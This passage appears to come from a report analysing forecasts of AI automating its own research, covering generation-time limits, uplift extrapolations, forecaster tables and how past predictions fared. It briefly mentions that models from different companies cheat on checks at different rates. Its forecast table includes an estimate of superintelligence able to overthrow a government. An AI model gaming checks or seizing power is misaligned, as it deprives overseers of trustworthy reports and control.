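In the earlier example with a total elasticity of 1.12, each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 12.5 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. He points out that in such equations feedback is instantaneous, but a company has to train, test and deploy a better model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time.

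If a generation can never take less than a month, there are at most 12 in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains become, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Cycle time also limits the speed of growth in Burtsev's model. If R is 1.2, the effect of an extra improvement grows in a year by at most 44% (1.2²) with six-month cycles, and can about double (1.2⁴) with three-month cycles.

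Some loops are already very short. An agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds or minutes, while a new way of training a model takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the AI changes. The scaffold experiments fit his prediction so far, since AIDE² found improvements less often as its run went on.

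In the sequence Ord considers plausible, progress starts at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can maintain. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time and growth speeds up. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth continues at a high but constant rate, and progress eventually levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the limits of physics if it comes from the design of neural networks, missing training data, or weaknesses in the AI that started the process.

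In 2025, Eth and Davidson made one of the best-known cases for a rapid acceleration. According to Ord, they considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten the time needed to train their successors, but did not assume this could continue forever. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that past progress in algorithms was too weak to accelerate without the additional feedback from AI. So none of these writers expects endless acceleration, but they leave open how much AI would improve before the acceleration ended. A tenfold improvement would have very different consequences from a millionfold one.

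Lambert expects the acceleration to be weak from the start. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because models become central to their own development, but friction removes much of the potential gain. Besides the limits on parallel agents, he points to the difficulty of improving many things at once. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is in the last 1 to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at something else. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of AI models, caused excitement while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job. He expects people to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, however good the models become.

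AutoML is a weak precedent because it searched through options people had laid out, whereas today's agents write and run whole experiments. Lambert's other points describe real losses, but they don't show that the losses will outweigh the gains. He gives reasons to expect a low R in the model but doesn't estimate it.

His forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" also depends on the measurement scale. Each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to the ECI, so exponential growth in efficiency appears as a straight line. Ord makes the same point about chess programs, whose progress looks linear in the usual ratings but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Lossy self-improvement would be compatible with a one-time move to a steeper straight line on the ECI, like the one METR may have found at Anthropic, but not with a line that kept getting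 steeper after the growth in staff and chips had slowed.

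## What does the record imply for forecasts?

By November 2026 many forecasters thought that AI could take over AI research in 2027 or 2028. Their dates depend heavily on how much AI is already speeding up that research, which nobody can measure well. Among forecasts made since 2023, some predicted too much progress and others too little. Coding models have overcome earlier failures, which is good evidence that they will keep improving at work a computer can check quickly, but weaker evidence that they will soon have good research judgement.

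### Who expects what, and when

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

On 10 November 2026, members of the same group published new forecasts for two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

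In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) forecasts a frontier model that can train its own successor with no human involvement. He argues that AI research is mostly engineering, which models can already do well. He is less confident about 2027 than about 2028 because he thinks research also takes some creativity, which models had not yet shown in a major way. If no such model exists by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

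OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated researcher that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but it has not given a probability of meeting it. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions.

Cotra calls her result a naive extrapolation. It assumes that faster research keeps producing better AI, which speeds up research further. Todd made his estimate in the spring, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that forecast dates should move earlier but thinks some people have overreacted.

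Two other forecasts come from interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave his in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind predicted slower progress in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Spring 2026 | Something like human-level general AI and an intelligence explosion | 3–4 years on trend, 1–2 if progress accelerates |
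| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model trains its successor alone | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
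| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Runaway improvement from software alone | 10–20% within three years |

Some of these forecasts are about different events. An AI that can train a successor unaided might still do it worse than people and AI working together, so Clark's event could happen before a superhuman researcher exists. Some of the disagreements are also smaller than they sound. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%, but both told Patel that the world needs a plan for one.

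### How a trend becomes a date

A forecast from August shows how such dates come about. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted to know when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. They call an AI this good an automated coder. An uplift of one means that AI adds nothing, so they subtracted one from the uplift in coding and assumed that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then

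months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes if the doubling time lengthens or shortens along the way.

| What happens to the trend | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
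|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | 15 | November 2027 |
| Every doubling takes five months | 21 | May 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | 29 | January 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last | 47 | July 2030 |
| Uplift levels off at 10 | – | Never |

In the first four cases, the second doubling is complete after 9, 10, 11 and 12.5 months. Even someone who could measure uplift perfectly would therefore struggle to tell an accelerating trend from a slowing one before the summer of 2027.

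The doubling time is partly a judgement. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. Taken literally, these figures imply a doubling every two months, which would put the arrival of the automated coder in spring 2027. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the second survey was about an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly. These choices move the date by a year. The starting value matters somewhat less, since starting at 4 instead of 2 brings the date forward by eight months.

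In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of them, which gave late 2027, extended the measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which track how much of the company's research and development AI performs. However, a rising share of automated tasks doesn't show how hard the last tasks will be to automate. The group also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. It was later when they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold.

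Most of these calculations rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The figure of 1.7 comes from METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with AI responsible for about 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at 1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or about 1.2. Todd had reached the same figure in the spring, using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would barely have changed since the spring, and much of the new case for 2027 would disappear.

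### The case for a slower course

Anthropic's report on self-improvement describes three possible futures, one of which is a stall. In the version mentioned earlier, research judgement levels off, and getting past that limit takes a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. In another, AI is capable enough, but the world can't supply enough chips, electricity or network capacity. A sudden shock to those supplies could also cause a stall. Anthropic expects large changes to the economy even if AI never improves again, because most organisations have barely begun to use existing models.

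Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because everything it can measure has kept improving. That is good evidence that no stall had begun by June 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, because capability scores don't predict slowdowns or chip shortages. The company considers it more likely that AI will do most of the work while people continue to set the direction. It argues that gains would still compound in that case, even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because each researcher could direct far more work.

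Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the size of the speed-up. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best models. The 98% figure fits a model in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 49 people achieve seven times as much as one. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

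OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The same square-root rule turns the first answer into an uplift of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%, though he expects the true effect to be larger. The question leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, so it understates AI's total contribution. But GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so it is a reasonable baseline for the acceleration METR measured from October 2025. People may also be reluctant to say they would trade away colleagues.

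Tadepalli also distinguishes automating AI research from reaching superintelligence. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack data about other kinds of work, and METR's assessment doesn't cover how hard it would be to get from automated AI research to superintelligence.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. The findings count against the view that extra research labour barely helps when computing power is scarce. They don't test a milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that scarce computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. AI research could therefore become fully automated, and much faster, before the acceleration stalled.

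Erdil's doubts are also about feedback with fixed computing power and data. He thinks there is too little evidence that it would continue through many tenfold improvements. His median date for full automation is 2040, a slow forecast by current standards, but he still expects rapid progress before then. By the end of 2027, he expects AI to beat any computer game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

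### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions of a plateau have a poor record so far. Todd recalls people saying in 2024 that pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, was "hitting a wall", at about the time Epoch AI's capability index began to rise faster. Jamie Twiss wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had reached a plateau in 2025. Within three months, the longest time horizon measured by METR had roughly tripled. In both cases, critics had noticed real weaknesses but wrongly inferred that overall progress had stopped.

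Some cautious forecasts have held up better. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a trend-breaking breakthrough. He considered it unlikely that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings away. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest estimate for the 50% horizon, it will reach a month in the spring of 2028, and his forecast will have been right by only a few months.

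*AI 2027* was too early on several measures. In August 2025, Aaron Staley pointed out on tdo's page that the scenario predicted a best SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that month, when the actual record was 75%. Another commenter noted that its fast-growth curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, about four times what Opus 4.6 managed the following February. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At those speeds, a predicted year of progress takes 16 to 18 months. That is fairly accurate for such a detailed scenario, and a delay of that size is very different from a stall.

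The group then erred in the other direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group had thought that uplift was much further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than the other measures were. Even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. When METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speedup, the group concluded that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Either uplift grew extraordinarily fast in the autumn, or one of the two assessments was badly wrong. Both are possible, since uplift is much harder to measure than a benchmark score.

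Cotra's forecasts of time horizons swung less. Her median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was too low. By May, according to Clark, she thought it was not unreasonable to expect about 100 hours. That looks somewhat too high given METR's November figure of about a working week.

Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that OpenAI planned an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. OpenAI announced the intern on schedule, but the company itself judged whether it had met the target. The intern carries out well-defined tasks, whereas the researcher would have to decide what to work on, so meeting the first deadline is little evidence that OpenAI will meet the second.

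Patel argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job made them less productive. He still thinks so, but he has changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). A lasting weakness in one ability need not prevent progress in AI research if the research doesn't depend much on that ability.

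### What vanished failures can predict

Anthropic's argument that research taste will improve, just as models' ability to explain jokes did, depends on which past failures count as similar. Suppose that in 2023 critics listed 20 tasks that models failed at, 16 with answers a computer could easily check and four that required judgement. If models have since learned to do 15 of the 16 but only one of the four, they have overcome 80% of the list. The one in four would be a better guide than the 80% to whether they will overcome the next failure of judgement. People also remember jokes and riddles as examples because models got better at them.

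The real record is less tidy than this.

| Ability | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs so that the project's tests pass | 2% (October 2023) | 94% on an easier, screened set (April 2026) |
| Reproducing published research from its code and data | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Choosing the secure way to write code, average of many models | 55% (2025) | almost the same (spring 2026) |
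| Suggesting a better next step where a researcher took a wrong turn | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The second row comes from CORE-Bench, which Clark uses to argue that AI is acquiring the skills that research needs. The first two abilities improved greatly, and a program can score both. But a program can also detect many security holes, and the average model hardly improved at avoiding them. A check helps only if a developer uses it in training or makes the agent act on it. The large differences between companies in how often their models cheat also suggest this. The disappearance of one failure is therefore better evidence that another will disappear if the other has a similar check and developers have a reason to train against it.

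Research judgement can't be checked instantly, yet the last row shows that it improved within five months. This gives some support to Anthropic's view, although Claude rarely improved on researchers' good choices. Lifland and colleagues also mention preliminary, unpublished results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste with verifiable answers.

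A developer can check a model's research taste by having it predict which experiment will work and then running the experiments, but this can take a lot of compute. If each experiment takes 45 minutes on one chip, testing a thousand proposals takes 750 chip-hours. If each uses a thousand chips for a month, it takes about 730 million chip-hours, almost a million times as much. Models' judgement about small, quick experiments should therefore improve much sooner than their judgement about large ones, unless the skill carries over. The ability to choose research programmes that take years to produce results would be even harder to train this way.

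Forecasts for 2027 depend on how much AI development needs good judgement about long-term directions. If Clark and Anthropic are right that most progress is routine engineering, AI could automate most of the work before it develops that judgement.

PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Clark describes, tests the inference from past failures more directly. An agent takes a small language model and trains it further to do better on a chosen test. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28%, while versions that human researchers had trained scored 51%. The task is real AI development with an automatic score, so the gap should close about as quickly as earlier ones did. If it stayed open through several generations of models, that would be evidence against forecasts of fast progress, even on work that is easy to check.
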